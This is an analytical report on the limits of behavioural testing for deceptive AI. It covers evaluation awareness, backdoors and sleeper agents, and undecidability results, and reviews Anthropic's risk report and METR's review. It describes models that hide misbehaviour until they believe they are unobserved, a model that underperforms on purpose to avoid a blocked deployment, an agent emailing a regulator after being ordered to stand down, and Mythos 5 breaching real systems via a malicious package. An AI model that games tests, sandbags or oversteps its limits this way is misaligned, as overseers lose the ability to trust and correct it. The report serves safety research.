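A more patient model could behave perfectly until one large opportunity arrives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an early and influential account of deceptive alignment, illustrates the reasoning with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its aim is to reach corner B in as many of five rounds as possible. The developers can change its aim only after the first or second round. If the robot goes to B in the first round, they change its aim, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave its aim unchanged, and it can go to B in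 the last three.

A failure rate describes a model like this poorly, because q is zero until the model believes that misbehaving will no longer lead to its modification. Suppose it then misbehaves once in 100 million conversations. Ruling out that rate would take 300 million tests that the model didn't recognise, or about 26 billion tests with the detector's recognition rates. Even then, some of the tests would have to contain whatever triggers the misbehaviour. In one of Redwood's examples, the model acts only when its context contains at least a million tokens, including machine learning papers written after its release, so testers would have to fake those papers convincingly before the release.

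However, the model can mistake a staged opportunity for a real one. If it would take any large opportunity it believed to be real, then q is 1 in tests that offer one. With d at 0.99, 299 such tests have a 95% chance of catching it, whereas the 10,000 ordinary tests had a 63% chance. But a large opportunity is more suspicious than a small one, and if that raises d to 0.9999, testers need about 30,000 staged opportunities for the same 95% chance.

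### When the recognition rate is unknown

Nobody knows d for a deceptive model. Testers can measure how well a cooperative model labels tests, but a deceptive one has a reason to give wrong answers.

When d is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change the number of tests required. Suppose a detector misses 11 tests out of 1,000, so d is estimated at 0.989. The 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 0.55% to 2%, so the requirement of 258,000 tests could be anywhere from about 145,000 to 515,000. If the detector misses none of the 1,000, the interval includes zero, and the developer cannot justify any finite number of tests.

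Uncertainty about d also limits how far clean tests can lower the probability of deception. If a deceptive model is equally likely to recognise 99% of tests or all of them, 10,000 clean tests lower the probability of deception from 5% to 3.5%, rather than to the 1.9% they would reach if the recognition rate were known to be 99%. With this uncertainty, further clean tests can't lower the probability below 2.6%, because a deceptive model with perfect recognition would pass every test. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 2, the value that Redwood considers plausible. Even if the chance of perfect recognition were only 10%, the factor couldn't exceed 10.

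More capable models may have a higher d, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such pattern in 11 models from three families. Manek measured how well a probe could tell tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.75 at 14 billion.

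The two studies used different models, and the 2025 study excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous. A probe's score isn't the same as d. When Manek asked the models directly, the smallest Gemma 2 was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. None of these models is comparable to the leading models of 2026, in which OpenAI has seen more signs of awareness from one version to the next. Developers therefore can't predict d from a model's size and have to estimate it again for each release. If d rises from 98.9% to 99.9%, the test suite has to be 11 times as large to justify the same bound.

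### A model that is careful everywhere

A high d doesn't weaken the bound if f is equally high. A model that classifies 99% of both tests and real interactions as tests has a recognition ratio of 1, so the usual 3,000 clean tests are enough. If d is 0.989 and f is 0.95, the developer needs about 13,600 clean tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about suspicion caused by the task itself. If a model does the same tasks in tests and in real use, a task that looks like a test will raise suspicion in both, so the results still represent real use. But the institute notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which people probably don't yet give to models. Given such a task, a model has good reason to suspect a test, and there is no matching real use in which it would be equally suspicious.

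Developers could try to raise f by continuing to run realistic tests after release, so that the model can never be sure an opportunity is real. A deceptive model might then behave well indefinitely, and it would count as aligned in the narrow sense of not misbehaving in use. But it would behave well only while it remained uncertain. If it learned a reliable sign of real use and f fell from 99% to 5.4%, its real failure rate would rise about 95-fold. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 11, even though the model's aims and test results had not changed.

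### When realism is worth more than volume

According to the formula, running ten times as many tests lowers the bound as much as cutting the recognition ratio tenfold. In the example with a 5% prior and separate tests, either change reduces the probability of deception from 1.9% to about 1 in 420,000. More realistic tests usually cost more, but cutting the ratio tenfold is cheaper than running ten times as many tests if it makes each test less than ten times as expensive.

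Such a cut is possible only if the ratio starts high. If the model recognises 98.9% of tests, testers only have to bring that rate down to 89%. If it recognises 50%, the ratio is 1.9, and making every test unrecognisable would only lower it to 0.95, halving the number of tests. A developer who wanted a much lower bound would have to run more tests.

Replaying old conversations removes nearly all of the penalty. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones, so the ratio is close to 1. On these figures, 3,000 replays justify the same bound as 258,000 traditional tests. But ordinary conversations rarely contain a large opportunity to misbehave, so testers still need artificial scenarios for a model that might be waiting for one.

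Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways to make the artificial scenarios in Petri audits more realistic. In the first, the auditor drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy picks the most realistic. The second method is for coding tasks. It runs the tested model inside real software such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those it would have in deployment.

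The researchers then showed the tested model pairs of records, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Revising the messages raised the rate at which the model chose the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. On coding tasks, the two methods together did better than either alone.

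For about the same cost as revising every message, the auditor could take 235 turns instead of 30, almost eight times as many. Nobody has established that the share of audits a model takes for real rises in proportion to the figures above, but if it did, the revisions would cut the recognition ratio by a factor of 2.6 to 6 for these three models. That is less than the gain in turns, so by the formula, taking more turns might seem the better choice.

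But the auditor used the extra turns to explore several branches of one scenario, so they were not extra independent tests. The selected branches were three to five times as long as an ordinary audit. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch scored 18%, compared with 28% for the revised audits in the same experiment. The extra turns did bring out more misbehaviour. On all three models in this comparison, the worst branch was more concerning than the revised audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recommend more turns for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which they think rarely game their tests. They recommend realism when the developer fears that a model is gaming its tests.

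A more realistic test may also give a model less reason to misbehave. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to contact. It misbehaved less in the revised audits, but they never combined these circumstances, so it may not have become harder to provoke. The formula assumes that q is the same in tests and in real use, so its bound would be too low if realistic tests left out temptations that the model will meet in deployment.

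The method also relies on the tested model to judge whether drafts are realistic, and a deceptive model could approve drafts it knows are fake. A different model can judge them instead. In a small trial on GPT-5.5, using Opus 4.8 as the judge also kept the audits closer to their intended purpose.

The advantage of making tests more realistic, rather than adding more, is clearest when the tests share a cue. In the earlier example, the model has a 99% chance of recognising the single test format, and running ten times as many tests leaves the probability of deception at 4.95%. Using a format that the model has a 90% chance of recognising lowers the probability to 4.5%. Using ten unrelated formats of that kind, with 1,000 tests each, lowers it to 1.8% without exceeding the developer's original number of tests.

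## Why no finite number of tests proves alignment

Better tests can make deception less likely, but no number of them can rule it out. Researchers have reached this conclusion in three ways. Statistical theory shows that two models can produce the same test results but behave differently outside the tests. Cryptography shows that a model can contain a trigger that no practical search will find. Computability theory shows that no single procedure can check every program. Each argument rests on assumptions and has a counterargument that limits how much it proves.

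### Two models with one test record

The statistical argument is about identifiability, or whether data can single out one explanation from its rivals. Santos-Grueiro applies this idea to alignment tests. An evaluation regime, E, is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark or a series of attempts to provoke the model. It can produce only a finite set of histories, or records of what the testers sent and how the model responded. An alignment hypothesis describes how a model would respond after every possible history, including those that never come up in testing. The model may also observe a signal, Z, that tends to differ between tests and real use, such as the format of a prompt.

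Each hypothesis implies a probability for every possible set of test results. A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis implies the same probabilities. Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

- E covers only some of the possible histories.
- The hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour depends on Z.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every history in E and differ elsewhere.

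It follows that no test in E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes the probability of a history as a product, in which each term depends on what came before:

P(history) = P(message 1) × P(response 1) × P(message 2) × P(response 2) × …

The testers choose messages in the same way whichever hypothesis is true, and the responses have the same probabilities because the hypotheses agree throughout E. Each history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does every collection of histories. Even running the suite a million times would provide no evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

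The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which already says that the two models behave identically in every test. Any finite suite leaves some behaviour untested, so a pair like this exists for every suite, even if models cannot recognise tests. Evaluation awareness makes the pair more worrying, because a model that can use Z could misbehave only in real use.

A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and deployment. Agents have to cross a grid that contains fatal lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in deployment they are there only half the time. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. The other takes the safe route when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, they failed 0.024%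 and 48.4% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the second agent's failure rate, based on its tests, would have been about 0.014%, more than 3,000 times lower than its rate in deployment.

### A language model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro also built a language model that fits the theorem, using ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples. The model, a version of Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-3B, learned to answer every request with the label "refuse" if the system prompt said it was under evaluation and "comply" if the system prompt said it was deployed. The labels stood in for real behaviour, so the model never had to produce anything harmful. It gave the intended label every time on requests it had not seen before. A tester who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen only refusals.

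The switch depended heavily on the exact wording of the system prompts. Santos-Grueiro rephrased them without changing their meaning and ran 2,880 further tests, half with evaluation prompts and half with deployment prompts. The model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of these tests, and two thirds of its responses contained no valid label. With rephrased deployment prompts, it answered "refuse" 501 times and "comply", the hidden behaviour, only once.

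The experiment shows that a small model can have such a switch and that installing one is easy. It does not show that the model had a general concept of being tested. Santos-Grueiro also uses the experiment to answer the objection that training favours simple behaviour and so would avoid a hidden condition. That answer is weaker because the training examples made the condition explicit. If every example had included the evaluation prompt, refusing everywhere would have fitted the data as well as refusing only in evaluations, and the experiment does not show which the model would have learned.

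### Less recognisable tests and internal evidence

Tests still find faults and measure how a model behaves in the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that tests are useless or that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception. The paper suggests two ways to narrow the gap between test conditions and real use.

One is to make the signal less informative. If a test affects the model's behaviour only through what the model can observe, then

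V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest difference in any behaviour's probability between tests and real use. I is the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in (one bit is about 0.69 nats). One full bit would let the model tell them apart every time. If the observations carry a hundredth of a bit, V is at most 12 percentage points. The formula guarantees a difference below 1 in 1,000 only if they carry less than a millionth of a bit.

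This requirement is hard to meet because the observations include everything that differs between test inputs and real ones, even their topics. Replaying real conversations probably comes closest. Testers also can't easily confirm that they have met the requirement. They can train a classifier to separate tests from real use, but its success only puts a lower limit on I, and a more capable model may notice a difference the classifier missed.

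The other way is to look inside the model. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so recording their activations could separate hypotheses that behaviour alone cannot. Srivastava calculates how much data this would take with a probe that detects whether a hidden condition is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time when the condition is active and 90% of the time when it isn't, about 1.5 million samples from real use, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the real failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The method's main advantage is that this number does not grow if the condition is rarer in tests. But the developer needs samples from real use, and has to know how accurate the probe is on a condition that perhaps nobody has seen.

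A misaligned model's activations may contain nothing for a probe to find. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) distinguishes a model whose activations contain a conflict between its real and stated aims from one that is misaligned but fully endorses what it does. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the second kind is hard to detect from its activations. However, a model that isn't hiding its aims has less reason to behave better in tests than in use, so ordinary tests may catch it if they include the situations in which it misbehaves.

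### Looking for one trigger among many

Suppose now that a model has a trigger and that testers can send it any prompt. The two hypotheses now predict different responses to at least one prompt, so the testers' problem is to find such a prompt.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, consider M possible models that all earn the same reward. Each acts unusually in a different one of M situations and normally in the rest. An auditor who can see exactly how the model acts in n chosen situations will identify the right model with probability at most

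(n + 1) / M

If a model misbehaves in only one of a million situations, 1,000 tests have at most about a 0.1% chance of finding that situation, and a 95% chance takes about 950,000 tests. Shihab and colleagues stress that a large number of possible models does not by itself make the search hard. If every test halved the remaining possibilities, 20 tests would be enough to pick out one model in a million. The search is slow here because almost every test gives the same uninformative result.

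Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the clean results contain no hints about where the triggers are. Srivastava proves this for triggers scattered by a hash function, which assigns each input a number that looks random. Each new input the testers try has the same probability ε of being a trigger, so after m tests their chance of having found one is at most mε.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a limited search misses leaks in real language models. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 pairs of a secret and a trained model, they ran all 4,096 combinations of eight roles for the model, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. For 30 of the pairs, at least one prompt produced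 the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those 30. If only one prompt leaked the secret, the tester would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it.

Feng and Stiller also tried choosing prompts that resembled earlier leaks. This typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice, but in about 43% of cases it found no leak at all. Until the method found a first leak, it had nothing to compare new prompts with. In another experiment, a search program received credit for each part of a secret it recovered. The share of secrets still hidden fell from 82% after 16 attempts to 51% after 256. Testers could give this credit only if they already knew the secret.

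A search for catastrophic inputs may also find none because its budget was too small. The Alignment Research Center points out that a system's users may search with more resources than the developer's testers had. This is one reason the center is interested in estimating the probability of a failure without finding one.

### Sleeper agents and undetectable backdoors

Researchers call a deliberately planted trigger a backdoor. In the best-known experiments on backdoors in language models, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive training on examples of good behaviour, training from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers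 look for prompts that cause misbehaviour and train the model to handle them properly. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

The researchers planted these triggers themselves, so the experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a trigger, but not that training is likely to create one. They also don't show whether a tester who didn't know about the trigger could have discovered the behaviour.

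*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator with a set of auditing tools could find behaviours implanted in 56 models that had been trained not to confess to them. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Success depended greatly on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audits harder. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know how it might have acquired a hidden behaviour, and so cannot easily judge how much reassurance to take from an audit that finds nothing.

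Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program approves any application that contains a valid signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then charge applicants for small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

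The bank can submit as many applications as it likes. To find even one on which the altered program differs from the original, it would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do. Seeing some of the doctored applications would not help the bank make a new one.

This first result hides the backdoor from someone who sees only the program's answers, but a person who read the code might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the whole network and its training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Neither kind of network is a language model. Feng and Stiller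 cite later work by Draguns and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In that work, testers cannot set off the backdoor if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

These proofs depend on assumptions about what testers can compute. In a related construction by Srivastava, each input has two parts, and the trigger is present when a secret function turns the second part into the first. The environment in which the model works can reverse the function, so it can put the trigger into every real input. With n-bit parts, a random test contains the trigger with probability 2^−n. But the proof fails if testers can compute the function, because they could then choose any second part and calculate the first. A developer with access to the network might be able to extract the function and do this. The signature scheme does not have this weakness, because being able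 to check a signature does not make it possible to forge one.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to deal with backdoors without detecting them. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company had followed the agreed training procedure. The bank could also add noise to each application to disrupt the trigger, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. A little extra training may not help, because the signature backdoor can persist through it. An AI developer that trains its own models is in a better position than the bank, because it controls the training and can keep records.

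### Whether ordinary training creates hidden triggers

In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, somebody creates a secret key and intends to use it, whereas nobody does this in ordinary training. Ordinary training also does little to favor a signature check, because the check would not change the network's results on the training data. A network seems unlikely to develop such a precise cryptographic calculation by accident, although the proofs do not address how likely this is.

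Ordinary training does produce simpler triggers, such as the single fraction behind most of one model's errors on the juggling problem, or the threat of a blocked deployment that led OpenAI's o3 to underperform. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites a finding by Greenblatt and colleagues as a sign that training incentives alone can produce deception that depends on recognising a test. Testers found the triggers in the first two examples, so those examples are not evidence of triggers that nobody can find.

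A capable deceptive model might choose its own trigger rather than acquire one in training. The model in the Alignment Research Center's example waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Checking the solution would be an ordinary reasoning task that needed no special circuit in the network. For a model that nobody has sabotaged, the search argument therefore depends mainly on whether training can produce hidden aims and the ability to plan around tests. If it can, the model has many possible triggers to choose from. Otherwise, the remaining triggers are probably accidental, and varied testing is more likely to find them.

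### Rice's theorem

Even testers who can read a model's code, and not only its answers, face a limit. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. A semantic property depends on what a program does, not how it is written, and is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

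Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume we already have a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output. Always satisfying the judge is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide for every possible AI whether it has that property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever lies to its user. For any program A, one could write a new program that silently runs A and then tells a lie. The new program lies if and only if A finishes, so the algorithm could also be used to determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program, so an algorithm that always detects lying cannot exist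 either.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that prints "no" in response to everything is easy to verify. The theorem also concerns programs with no limit on their memory or running time.

### Finite, but too large to check

A language model does have such limits, because it accepts a bounded number of tokens and does a fixed amount of calculation to produce each new token. Melo and colleagues point out that if a network's input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs and show every output to the judge. The problem is therefore decidable for one such network, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

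The number of inputs is an obstacle, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token inputs is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

A machine that had run a billion billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 tests by now. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo and colleagues, gives 2^80, or about 10^24, as an example of a tractable number of steps. That many tests would cover every four-token prompt but not every five-token prompt.

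Even a complete test covers only the conditions under which the model ran. Feng and Stiller ran all 4,096 prompts for each secret through the models twice, once in groups of eight and once one at a time, with random sampling turned off. One secret leaked on one prompt in the grouped run but on none in the ungrouped run. For models that had never learned the secrets, about a third of the outputs differed between the two runs, though none contained a leak. Repeating the ungrouped run in the same order reproduced every output.

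A proof can cover every input without trying each one, just as a mathematician can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Feng and Stiller studied how hard it is to find such proofs when the certifier has a complete description of the model. A leak is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the prompt that causes it. In their general setting, certifying that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete. This means that some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer can check quickly, unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Certification appears to be even harder if the model's outputs are random and the certifier has to show that no prompt causes a leak with more than a given probability. These results describe the worst case, so a particular model could still have a short proof.

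Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the alignment of an AI that can rewrite itself cannot be verified, even if the AI is always a finite system. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. A self-modifying AI could become many different finite systems, and Gumbau Mezquita holds that a guarantee of its safety would have to cover all of them.

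Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, although checking it may be intractable. A developer who releases one fixed model at a time faces only this narrower problem. Even for a system that changes, the result rules out a procedure that judges every possible change correctly. A developer could do without such a procedure by rejecting every change it couldn't verify, although this would sometimes mean rejecting a safe improvement.

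### Systems designed for verification

Programmers already make this kind of trade. Some programming languages only run programs that a checker can show to be free of certain errors, which rules out some programs that would have worked. Melo and colleagues want AI developers to work in the same way, starting from components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties.

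In their simplest design, the judge examines each output before anyone sees it and replaces any unacceptable one with a fixed acceptable response. The combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects, however the model inside it behaves. The proof is valid, but it leaves the judge with the difficult task of recognising unacceptable outputs. If the judge cannot recognise a deceptive answer, the system may deceive its users and still satisfy the theorem.

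Agents complicate the design because they run a model in a loop. Each step finishes, but the whole task might not, and approving each output separately doesn't show that the whole sequence is acceptable. In the earlier version of the paper, Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that guaranteeing the system halts makes it possible to check alignment but does not make the system aligned.

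Feng and Stiller identify a restricted language model that an algorithm can certify efficiently. In its early layers, each position uses information only from a few nearby tokens. A single attention head, a component that combines information from the whole input, then produces one of two possible outputs. The algorithm finds the worst possible input by working through the positions in order and storing only the last few tokens, so it doesn't have to try every combination. With two layers that each look across the whole input, certification can become co-NP-complete again, even with one head per layer. Today's large models have many such layers, with many heads in each, so the efficient algorithm does not extend to them.

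### Certainty and justified confidence

A successful proof would still depend on a definition of misbehaviour and on the deployed system running as assumed in the proof. Tests provide less assurance than a proof because they cover only a sample of inputs. But the three arguments can't be used to estimate how likely it is that a model that has passed every test is misaligned, and a developer can have good reasons to think it unlikely.

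Suppose that, before testing, a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is aligned, a 38% chance that it has ordinary faults the tests would certainly reveal, and a 2% chance that it is deceptive and would recognise and pass every test. If all the tests are clean, ordinary faults are ruled out, so the probability of alignment rises to 97% and the probability of deception rises to 3%. The odds of alignment against deception stay at 30 to 1. The clean results justify much more confidence in the model, but more tests of the same kind would not raise it further.

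To improve the 30 to 1 odds, the developer needs evidence that a deceptive model would be less likely to produce than an aligned one. This evidence could come from tests that a deceptive model wouldn't recognise as tests, from the model's activations, or from knowledge of how training shapes a model's aims. Kaur requires a large enough sample and representative inputs, and also that good performance reflect something more general than having learned to pass the tests.

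An outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind raised similar concerns. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had argued from test results that its model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case with three objections: the tests of situational awareness were narrow, the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested, and DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could. It also draws on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a black box cannot by themselves provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. Running the same tests more often would not answer any of these objections.

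## A developer's risk report and its outside review

No set of tests can rule out deception, so developers who use and release models need other reasons to think the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, explains why the company thought the models it had on 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The most capable of these were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the company's argument.

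### How Anthropic divided the risk

Anthropic assessed the risk that a model would use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, making a later catastrophe more likely. It listed eight ways a model could do this, such as doing deliberately poor work on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, however much harm they cause.

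The company divided misalignment into three kinds and treated the risk from each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The table shows the main claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
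| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low | Likely |

Pervasive misalignment appears in many situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for both to miss, as with the model that misreports its work whenever a certain company is mentioned. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. A deceptive model that recognises tests would then belong in the last row, where Anthropic is less sure of its conclusion than in the row above.

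Taken at face value, these claims would make the overall risk very low. Anthropic rated it low rather than very low, to allow for uncertainty. Its risk ratings had risen during the year. In February, it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, and in April it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models.

### Four arguments and one assumption

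Anthropic gave four arguments that its models had no unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. It thought two of the arguments made such misalignment unlikely and the other two made it only somewhat unlikely, but that all four together made it very unlikely.

One argument was that earlier Claude models had similar training and had shown nothing of the kind. Another was that when Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their misbehaviour was easy to notice. The company doubted that ordinary training would produce anything as extreme, but became less sure after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that misbehaved in use but had shown no sign of it in training. Finally, its alignment assessment of the new models had found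 no such misalignment.

Only the alignment assessment depends mainly on tests of the new models, so evaluation awareness does not directly undermine the other three arguments. Anthropic held that it only partly undermines the assessment. But the company listed evaluation awareness as a limitation of its case, and Kumari reports that Anthropic considered its measurements of it imperfect. Anthropic also accepted that models might understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe, which would make gaps easier to exploit.

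thezvi thinks Anthropic underestimates the problem, because a dangerously misaligned model would undermine the tests far more than a typical model would. In the recognition formula, too, what matters is how many tests the deceptive model itself would recognise, and it has the most to gain from recognising them.

All four arguments also rely heavily on Anthropic's assumption, which it defends separately, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the methods it uses to check on them. The company based this on evidence that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moment to act. If earlier models had been good at these things, Anthropic's failure to notice any severe misalignment in them would mean little. Anthropic accepts that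 many of its other claims would fail if the assumption were false. thezvi notes that the evidence for it comes largely from tests, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during testing.

### METR's review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

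The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. If a developer would probably rate the risk as low either way, its rating is weak evidence. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal version of the report and called their own work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes, mainly in wording, but did not change the conclusions. The company has since promised outside evaluators more access. For an investigation of several hacking incidents, it agreed to let METR read transcripts from well beyond the period in question and speak to staff, who are allowed to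 share confidential information.

METR had raised similar doubts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of the assessed models' limited capabilities. In March 2026, it again agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, this time for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour.

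### What limited capability can show

A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe for now, whatever its aims. Limited capability is therefore attractive as evidence, because testers don't need to find out how the model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. But they still have to measure what the model can do, and it may underperform on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 sometimes did when a high score would have blocked its deployment. Testers can make this less likely by training the model on the task or rewarding it for success, but a low score still shows only that their methods did not produce a higher one.

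The argument also becomes out of date as models improve. METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A model that does more of the research has more chances to sabotage it. Doing research and hiding sabotage are different skills, but the same improvements in planning may help with both.

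### Evidence from real incidents

A model's record in public use can provide evidence that prepared tests cannot. In its March review, METR based some of its confidence in Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against misbehaviour that people would notice, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that a model hides.

In July 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

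In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, two would have had about a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

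The incidents are also relevant to the first row of Anthropic's table. The company considers them severe cases of two known faults (recklessness and biased reasoning) and has changed its view of how much harm those faults can do. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts of those tests when it published the risk report.

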